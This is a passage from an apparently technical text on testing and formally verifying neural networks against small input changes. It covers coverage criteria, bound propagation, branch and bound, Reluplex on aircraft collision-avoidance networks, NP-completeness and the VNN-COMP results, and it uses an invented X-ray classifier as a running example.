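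All three records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a filter to networks that others had trained. When a value inside the network is close to its usual average, the filter replaces it with that average. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. But the filter flattens the gradient, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain could come from weakening the attack's search. On a much smaller network, they tried an attack fitted to the filter, and it removed only a small part of the gain. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the record network would do equally well. RobustBench's maintainers regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and ask outsiders to submit lower figures if they find them.

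Making a network more robust also lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. Bunzel found that defended networks did worse on these images than undefended ones by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. However, only about half of the comparisons were between networks of the same design; the rest used similar designs. If adversarial training lowered the X-ray network's sensitivity by 3.5 points, from 97 to 93.5 per cent, it would no longer meet the promised 95 per cent.

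Larger networks and more training data are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and extrapolated from the results to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, roughly how well people did on the attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

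### The stopping rule for avionics software

A search for failures has no natural end. A tester can stop when extra attack steps and new attacks no longer find failures, but the defences that were later broken could have met the same standard. Software engineers usually prefer a coverage criterion, a rule for how much of a system, or of its input space, a set of tests must exercise.

For the most critical aircraft software, developers must meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a point where the program takes one of two paths, and its conditions are the yes-or-no questions that determine which. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Suppose the hospital's software sends an X-ray to the network only if the patient is an adult, the patient is standing and the scanner is on the list. Four tests are enough: one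 in which all three conditions hold, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. Testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions joined this way, MC/DC takes 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

This works because a programmer has written the important distinctions into the code as decisions, whereas the X-ray network's distinctions are in its weights. The network's code contains only two decisions. ReLU checks whether a number is positive, and a single X-ray will produce both positive and negative numbers. The other decision compares the score with the threshold. Two X-rays, one that the network flags and one that it doesn't, would therefore achieve full MC/DC, whatever the network had learned.

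### Neuron coverage

Researchers responded by counting neurons instead of branches. A neuron is one of the sums in a layer together with its ReLU or similar function. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. It appeared in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. We can calculate it with a threshold of 0 for Bollig's small network, which has three neurons and should return the larger of two numbers.

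| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1.39 | 1.96 | 1.03 | 3.05 | 3 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 10.3 | 10.85 | 10 |
| 0 and −10 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 | 10.06 | 0 |

The first input alone activates all three neurons, so coverage is 100 per cent after one test, although the network is badly wrong for 0 and −10. Larger networks are not much harder to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100 per cent coverage.

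Later criteria are stricter. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron took in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. With five sections per neuron, the input (3, 2) reaches only 3 of the 15 sections in Bollig's network. But a tester could reach all 15 without trying a negative number. For example, the input (0, −10) gives neuron values of 0, 0 and 10.3, and each of these also occurs for some pair of numbers between 0 and 10.

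No input in that range switches the first neuron off and the third on, so only the combination is new. Some criteria therefore count combinations. DeepCT, which *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) lists among the successors, counts combinations of neurons within a layer. DeepCover adapts MC/DC, with neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. In Bollig's network, a rule that covered every pair of neurons would require the tester to try something like 0 and −10. But the number of combinations to test rises quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs, each with four on-off combinations, and about 10 to the power 301 combinations of all its neurons.

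### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A coverage criterion is useful as a stopping rule only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. In 2019, Li and colleagues suggested that earlier programs that generated tests for high coverage may have found errors because they were also searching for adversarial examples. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that deliberately raising neuron coverage produced test sets that found fewer errors and whose images were less natural. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* reached the conclusion in its title.

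*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers selected subsets of test inputs, measured each subset's coverage by several criteria and counted the faults it revealed. One criterion, based on how far a test input's neuron values lie from those of the training data, showed no statistically significant correlation with faults for any data set or network. The researchers concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

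Defenders of coverage reply that the early criteria were badly designed. Yuan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that sorting a neuron's outputs into "on" and "off" discards information, and that neurons should not be treated as independent. Their measure, NLC, grows as a layer's outputs spread out and vary together. They report that NLC tracks both a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal faults.

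Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) question both NLC and the evidence for it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give an NLC of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order in which the tests are added. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the result by up to 10.42 per cent.

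NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, and they judged each criterion by whether it fit that assumption. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage and diversity are different things, though they still consider NLC useful for guiding programs that generate tests.

### Covering the conditions of use

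Other criteria measure how well the tests cover the inputs instead of the neurons. Kim and colleagues describe one called Input Domain Coverage, which uses a second network to reduce each image to a short list of features and then checks which combinations of features the tests contain. They write that it correlates strongly with fault detection. But the second network chooses the features, and they may not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise.

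The maker of the X-ray network can write a more understandable list from the operating conditions. Four scanners, three age groups, three sizes of collapse, two sexes and two sides of the chest give 144 combinations. Twelve well-chosen X-rays are enough to include every pair of values at least once. Checking the test set against the list of pairs could reveal, for example, that it has no small collapses from the fourth scanner. One correct answer for each pair would not show that the network works on such cases, since ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent takes 59 correct answers. A maker can complete such a list, and an assessor can check it, but it covers only the differences that somebody thought of.

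### Judging a robustness test report

An assessor who receives a robustness test report can put the following questions to the maker.

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which property, limit and images did the tester use? | They differ from the written requirement, or nobody can explain the limit. |
| Which system did the tester attack? | The weights have changed since, or the test left out the hospital's software. |
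| Which searches did the tester run, and with what settings? | The tester used only random noise, or dropped parts of a standard suite. |
| How did the tester fit the search to this system? | The attack was designed for another system, or the maker lists no failed attempts. |
| Who ran the search? | Only the people who built the network took part. |
| Did the tester look for the five signs of a failing search? | There were no such checks, or the maker treats passing them as proof. |
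| What happened when the tester doubled the number of steps? | Robust accuracy was still falling. |
| Which figure does the maker report? | It is an average over several attacks, when an image should count as a success only if every attack on it failed. |
| Can an outsider check the counterexamples? | The tester did not save them, some exceed the limit, or no radiologist has looked at them. |
| How accurate is the network on unchanged images? | The figure is missing, or it comes from a different version of the network. |
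| What did the coverage criterion count, and what did the tests miss? | The maker offers a high percentage as evidence that no errors remain. |
| What does the maker conclude? | The maker calls the network "robust" when the tester's searches merely found no violation. |

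## How a verifier proves a property for every input in a region

A search that finds no way to remove the flag from an X-ray leaves the invented maker's noise clause open. A verifier can settle the clause for that X-ray by using the network's weights to reason about a whole region X at once. Here X contains every image whose pixels all lie within 2 grey levels of the original. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the property to be proved as

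for every x in X: ψ(f(x))

where f is the network and ψ is the requirement on its output. For a flagged X-ray, ψ says that the score stays above the threshold. In practice, verifiers ask the opposite question: is there an x in X whose output violates ψ? If the verifier finds one, it has refuted the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Verifiers usually treat brightness as continuous, so X also contains images with fractional grey levels. A proof then covers more images than the maker needs. But a counterexample may have fractional grey levels, so the maker has to check whether the flag still disappears after rounding them.

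### How ReLU divides a network into linear pieces

A ReLU is "on" when it leaves its input unchanged and "off" when it returns zero. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The ReLUs therefore divide the set of inputs into pieces, with one linear formula for each piece. Finding the highest or lowest output on a piece is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many variables. Verification is difficult because there can be so many pieces.

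In a small region, many ReLUs never change state. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between 3 and 5 for every image in X, that ReLU stays on. A ReLU is undecided if the verifier has not ruled out that its input is positive for some images in X and negative for others.

### One property, three methods

Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂

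and the property is that y never exceeds 0.25. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, y is always 0 and the property holds. A verifier has to establish this by a general procedure that also works for networks where nobody can see the answer.

Interval arithmetic calculates a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible difference is 1 − 0, and y is at most 1. This bound is true but too weak to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and allows h₁ to be 1 while h₂ is 0.

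The triangle relaxation keeps part of that connection. On a graph, ReLU runs flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to 1. The smallest triangle that contains this bent line has its corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ (x + 1)/2

The verifier requires only that h₁ and h₂ satisfy these inequalities for the same x. Averaging the two lower limits gives h₂ ≥ x/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 0.5 for every x. The relaxation reaches this value at x = 0, where it allows h₁ to be 0.5 and h₂ to be 0. This bound is half the interval bound but still above 0.25.

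Splitting the region at x = 0 removes the uncertainty. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs are on, so h₁ = h₂ = x and y = 0. If x is below 0, both are off and y = 0 again. The two cases cover the whole region, which proves the property.

| Method | Limits on h₁ and h₂ | Highest y allowed | Proves y ≤ 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Each lies between 0 and 1 | 1 | No |
| Triangle relaxation | Each lies in the triangle above the same x | 0.5 | No |
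| Splitting at x = 0 | Both equal x, or both equal 0 | 0 | Yes |

Splitting works well here because the verifier uses the exact linear formula on each part. If it used only intervals, its upper bound on y would still be 1 for x between 0 and 1, and it would have to cut that part into four pieces of width 0.25. Bounds that take less computation often require more cases.

### Bound propagation

In a larger network, the verifier calculates bounds layer by layer, a method called bound propagation. With intervals, it finds the highest value of a weighted sum by taking the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite to find the lowest value. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network.

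Interval bounds ignore how values depend on each other, and the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which each lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two values. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4.

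They also measured the effect in networks that read handwritten digits. To divide the work between two graphics processors, they used intervals for some of the values inside the networks, then compared the final bounds with those of a more precise method. A network with two layers of 256 neurons needed no such intervals, and the bounds agreed. With four layers, the lower bound was off by up to 5.64. With six, it was off by up to 792, which almost certainly makes it too loose to show which digit gets the highest score.

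The more precise method, CROWN, propagates linear formulas instead of plain numbers. For an undecided ReLU whose input t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, it uses

λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is the upper edge of the triangle, and the left-hand side is a line through the origin with a slope λ between 0 and 1. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of these lines, until it has bounded the output between two weighted sums of the original inputs. Since the inputs appear in the final formula, terms that depend on the same pixel can cancel out. The highest value of such a sum is easy to find, because the sign of each pixel's weight determines whether its highest or lowest brightness makes the sum larger.

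The choice of slope λ affects how tight the bound is. In the tiny network, λ = 0 gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 at x = 1, and λ = 1 gives y ≤ (1 − x)/2, which reaches 1 at x = −1. With λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 everywhere, as tight as the one from the full triangle. An extended version called α-CROWN adjusts the slope at each ReLU by gradient search to tighten the bound. Because even a poor slope gives a true bound, a failed search can prevent a proof but can't produce an incorrect one.

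Methods of this kind are sound but not complete. If the bound is too weak, the verifier can only return "don't know", as the first two methods did in the example.

### Turning ReLU into switches

Another approach is to describe each ReLU exactly and give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, set out the usual encoding. A ReLU with input t and output h gets a helper variable s and a switch z, which can only be 0 or 1:

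t = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z

M⁺ and M⁻ are numbers large enough that t always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If z is 0, s must be 0 and h equals t, so the ReLU is on. If z is 1, h must be 0 and the ReLU is off. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suitable M⁺ and M⁻ may not exist if the inputs have no limits, but the pixel values in an image always do, and bound propagation can supply M⁺ and M⁻.

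This encoding yields the triangle if z can take any value between 0 and 1. In the tiny network, where both limits are 1, h is then at most 1 − z and at most x + z. Adding the two inequalities and halving the result gives h ≤ (x + 1)/2, the upper edge of the triangle. Solvers for mixed-integer programs commonly start with this easier problem, where z can be fractional, and then fix the switches one at a time.

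### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first try a quick-to-compute bound and split the problem only if that bound is too weak. The following version splits on ReLUs.

```
to_do = [region X, with no ReLU fixed]

while to_do is not empty:
    take a case out of to_do
    calculate bounds on the output for this case

    if the bounds rule out every violation:
        go on to the next case
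    if some trial input in this case violates the property:
        stop and report "refuted" with that input
    if no ReLU in this case is undecided:
        solve the case exactly as a linear program
        if the program finds a violation:
            stop and report "refuted" with that input
        go on to the next case

    choose an undecided ReLU
    add the case in which it is on to to_do
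    add the case in which it is off to to_do

report "proved"
```

The two new cases together cover the old one, so no input is left out. Each split also fixes one more ReLU, so the procedure must end. The verifier is therefore complete if the arithmetic is exact.

Fixing the state of one ReLU often determines the state of others. If x is positive in the tiny network, both ReLUs are on, so a verifier that splits on h₁ can determine the state of h₂ without a second split. Tools use this in different ways. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024. It includes the split conditions in its bound calculation so that a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. NeuralSAT records combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur together and can then skip later cases that contain them. VeriNet can split the input ranges instead,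 which suits networks with few inputs but is poorly suited to images with a million pixels.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so k of them have up to 2^k combinations, each checked with one linear program. If a computer solves 1,000 linear programs per second, 20 undecided ReLUs take at most about 17 minutes, and 40 take at most about 35 years.

Many combinations may be impossible. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a straight line in the plane. Ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations occur over more than a line or a point. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general limit. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers, with up to n ReLUs in each layer except the last, has at most on the order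 of n^((ℓ − 1)d) linear pieces. Because the number of inputs is in the exponent, the limit is too large to help with the X-ray network and its million pixels.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a verifier could handle networks designed for a real task. Earlier dedicated tools had managed only very small networks, for example ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The networks in *Reluplex* were designed for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system's developers had planned to store the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. As a prototype, they replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

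Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It receives five numbers: the distance (ρ) and direction (θ) to the intruder, the direction the intruder is flying (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and how soon the aircraft will be at similar heights.

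Because these inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write properties as limits on them. One property says that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. An angle ψ near 3.14 means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

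Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with trial values for all variables and repairs those that break a rule, one after another. Reluplex also lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree until it repairs them. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this by checking whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1, can output 0.5. All values start at 0. The program sets the network's output to 0.5, then raises the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5 to make the sum correct. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the program raises the input, and with it x, to 0.5. The other ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is correct. All the values are now consistent, so the network can output 0.5, and the program found this without splitting any ReLU into separate cases.

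On the aircraft networks, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also kept tightening the bounds, and after it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often determined all the others. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers, a commercial one using the encoding with switches, answered three within a second and ran out of time on the other five, all of which required splitting.

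They then checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time for finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
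| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
| Four properties about the right advice in a specific situation | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | None |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. Thirty-five of the counterexamples came from 35 networks that gave "clear of conflict" the worst score. Katz and colleagues decided that these networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property had been too strict. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. It had also appeared in simulations, and they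 planned to retrain the network.

The size of the region greatly affected how hard a property was to verify. The strong-turn property, which Reluplex could not settle, covers almost every distance, direction and speed. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs. For one of them, proving robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each input value took 6 seconds, while proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. They could prove global robustness only for small networks, because the proof requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

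The successful proofs cover every input in their regions, unlike the 1.5 million simulated encounters used to test earlier versions of the system. But the proofs are only about the scores, and nobody had yet proved that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so their program was not strictly sound.

### Why verification is NP-complete

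Probably no program can avoid the explosion of cases for every network, because the verification question is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all quickly. Nobody has found such a method in decades of trying, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

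Katz and colleagues published a proof for ReLU networks, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of it and repaired them. The first half must show that deciding whether some input violates the property is in NP. A violating input could serve as the certificate, since it can be checked by running the network on it, but Katz and colleagues had not shown that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and solving a linear program quickly determines whether a matching violating input exists. It also follows that if any input violates the property, one of reasonable length does.

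The other half must show that the question is at least as hard as a known NP-complete problem. The proof uses 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. Bollig works through an example with four variables:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

We build a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A. For each condition, the network calculates

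1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

where a, b and c are the values of its three alternatives. The result is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the results, and the sum is 3 exactly when all three conditions hold. Setting C to 1 and the other variables to 0 achieves this. If a verifier can tell whether any input produces a sum of 3, it has solved the puzzle.

One problem remains, because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5. If every variable is 0.5, the alternatives in each condition add up to 1.5 and the condition counts as satisfied, so even a contradictory list would seem to have a solution. The network therefore needs an extra output that reveals fractional inputs. Katz and colleagues proposed

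ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

with a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to admit only values of x close to 0 or 1. But for ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the fractional input passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and required the result to be 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½, which is ½ only if x is 0 or 1. With this correction, a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

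Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result for one hidden layer to any threshold on the output and any input region with some width in every direction. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the problem is hard for deep networks even if each layer has only four neurons. Froese and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard to estimate a network's highest output to within any fixed factor. They add that, under a common assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no method can do much better in the worst case than going through all the linear pieces.

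### What hardness means for one network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, each complete verifier will be slow on some networks. The X-ray network may not be one of them, because the networks in the proof encode logical puzzles and a trained network may be much easier to verify. The aircraft networks each have 2 to the power 300 conceivable combinations of ReLU states, about 10 to the power 90, but the largest set of proofs, for 41 networks, needed only about 1.5 million splits in total.

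For a particular X-ray, the number of undecided ReLUs is a better guide to how long verification will take. Sälzer and Lange point out that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, and only the undecided ones require a split. The maker can count them by propagating bounds through the network before starting a long run. A complete verifier will finish if there are 20. With 100,000, it may still finish, because a few splits can decide many other ReLUs, but this isn't guaranteed. If the run reaches its time limit, the property is neither proved nor refuted.

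A counterexample showing that a property is false is easy to check, but no one knows how to give every true property a certificate that is as easy to check. The record of a proof may contain millions of cases.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be easier to verify than the other. The tiny network outputs 0 for every x between −1 and 1, and so does a network that computes 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂. For the second network, interval arithmetic immediately gives an upper bound of 0.1, which proves that the output never exceeds 0.25. If h₁ and h₂ were both ReLU(x + 1) instead, no ReLU would be undecided, and a single linear program would prove the same property.

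Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to bring the score for each image closer to its label. Training for verifiability also calculates the worst score that the propagated bounds allow in the region around the image, and adjusts the weights to improve that score too. Intervals are practical for this because they can be calculated quickly enough to use at every training step. The training program can also penalise undecided ReLUs, so that a verifier later has fewer of them to split into cases.

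Alternatively, the maker can restrict the network's design. Froese and colleagues consider input-convex networks, whose output can only curve upwards along any straight line of inputs. For these networks, a computer can quickly calculate a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is L and an X-ray scores 0.1 above the threshold, no change smaller than 0.1/L can remove the flag. This method measures a change by adding up the sizes of the changes to all pixels. The noise clause instead uses the largest change to any one pixel, and for that measure their method is fast only if the network has few inputs. The design also excludes many useful functions, such as a score that is high for medium brightness and low for very dark and very bright images.

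Training for verifiability usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Suppose the invented X-ray network detects a small collapse by adding up how much the pixels along the edge of the lung differ from their surroundings. The faint line from the earlier example, 3,000 pixels that differ by 10 grey levels, adds 30,000 to the sum. Since the line can appear in different places, the sum has to include 20,000 pixels. Changing each of them by 2 grey levels in the worst direction lowers the sum by 40,000, more than the line contributes. Random noise would practically never do this, but the training is based on the worst case, so it will reduce the network's use of this sum, even though the sum may be the best sign of a small collapse.

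The loss of accuracy depends on the task, the network and the perturbation limit, so the maker has to measure it. It could well exceed the loss from adversarial training, which uses a bad image that an attack finds in the region. A bound must cover the worst image and often overestimates how bad it is, so training on bounds sets a stricter requirement. An X-ray network trained this way might satisfy the noise clause on more of the 200 X-rays but fall short of the promised sensitivity.

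## What current verifiers can prove

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost, so the results are more independent than a developer's own figures. However, the teams that build the tools also propose many of the test problems.

### The 2025 competition

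In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams entered and one withdrew, leaving seven tools for the organisers to rank. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each problem in a benchmark consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "don't know", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On one benchmark, the tool CORA gave 11 right answers and one wrong one, so it scored −40 points.

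The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the regular benchmarks, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on four of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Networks | Region | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 45 networks with 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs each | Wide ranges of distance, angle and speed | 75% | 25% | 0% |
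| Indoor objects seen by a robot | 100 networks with 0.5 to 7.4 million weights and 5,376 inputs | Tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 mm | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2 networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million weights and 3,072 inputs | Small changes to one test photograph | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Digits and small photographs | 9 networks with seven layers of 250 neurons | Small changes to one test image | 12% | 73% | 15% |

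When Katz and colleagues examined the aircraft networks in 2017, Reluplex needed many hours for some properties and left five checks unfinished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Another benchmark had 100 networks encoding 3-SAT puzzles, which are used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Three tools solved all of these too, although the puzzles had at most 100 variables.

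These percentages do not measure the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle. For CIFAR-100, the proposers had removed the photographs that a simple bound could settle, so only harder ones remained. The fourth benchmark had short time limits to reward fast tools.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next contest, which ended in Lisbon in July 2026. It had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, and second was vibecheck, whose code two researchers produced in two months with an AI programming tool.

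One entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It uses gradients to search for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It came ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools, so the maker of the X-ray network could reasonably start with an equally simple tool.

The 2026 contest also introduced a new file format for properties. The old format could not express properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as global robustness.

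### How large a network can be

Published statements about how large a network verifiers can handle seem to contradict each other. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. *Vancomycert*, citing the 2024 competition, states that the verifier Marabou can handle networks with up to 68 million "nodes". Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, describe verifiers as practical only for relatively small networks, and they verify one with 64 neurons in its hidden layers.

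The 68 million are probably weights rather than neurons. The largest network in one group listed by the 2025 competition has 68 million weights, and weights can far outnumber neurons, since two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each can have a million weights between them. The networks in this group generate a picture of a car at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Although large, the networks have only five inputs, each varying within a small range. Three tools settled all 21 problems in the group.

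| Figure | What it counts | Property |
|---|---|---|
| A few million (Manino and colleagues) | Neurons | Properties in general, with the best results on robustness to small changes |
| 68 million (*Vancomycert*) | Probably weights | The estimated distance stays near the requested one while five inputs vary slightly |
| 64 (Corsi and colleagues) | Neurons | A robot avoids unsafe actions across the whole range of its sensors |

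None of these figures is a general limit. Even a very large network may have few undecided ReLUs if only a few inputs vary by small amounts, whereas Reluplex took hours on the aircraft networks, which have only 300 ReLUs each.

### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after nearly every step. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

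SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls when its input rises. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, it can fall slightly. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994. A proof that the SoftSign formula never decreases therefore does not apply to the program that computes it.

The order of calculation also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different machines may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years.

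For the invented X-ray network, rounding matters most when a proof succeeds narrowly. If the verifier shows only that the score stays above the threshold of 0.5, a rounding error could still remove the flag. The maker could instead ask for a proof that the score stays above 0.51, which would keep the flag safe as long as rounding changes the score by less than 0.01. The rounding error seems likely to be that small, but someone still has to show this for the hospital's computer.

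Manino and colleagues tested whether eight verifiers for ordinary software could check a neural network's actual program, including its rounding. They wrote 912 test problems with known answers in the programming language C, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11 per cent of the problems, a wrong one for 3 per cent and none for the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them code for the mathematical functions they lacked hardly helped.

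Some neural network verifiers do account for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that its results are sound for rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. PyRAT came third in both years. Such a claim needs to cover rounding in both the deployed network and the verifier's calculations.

### When the verifier is wrong

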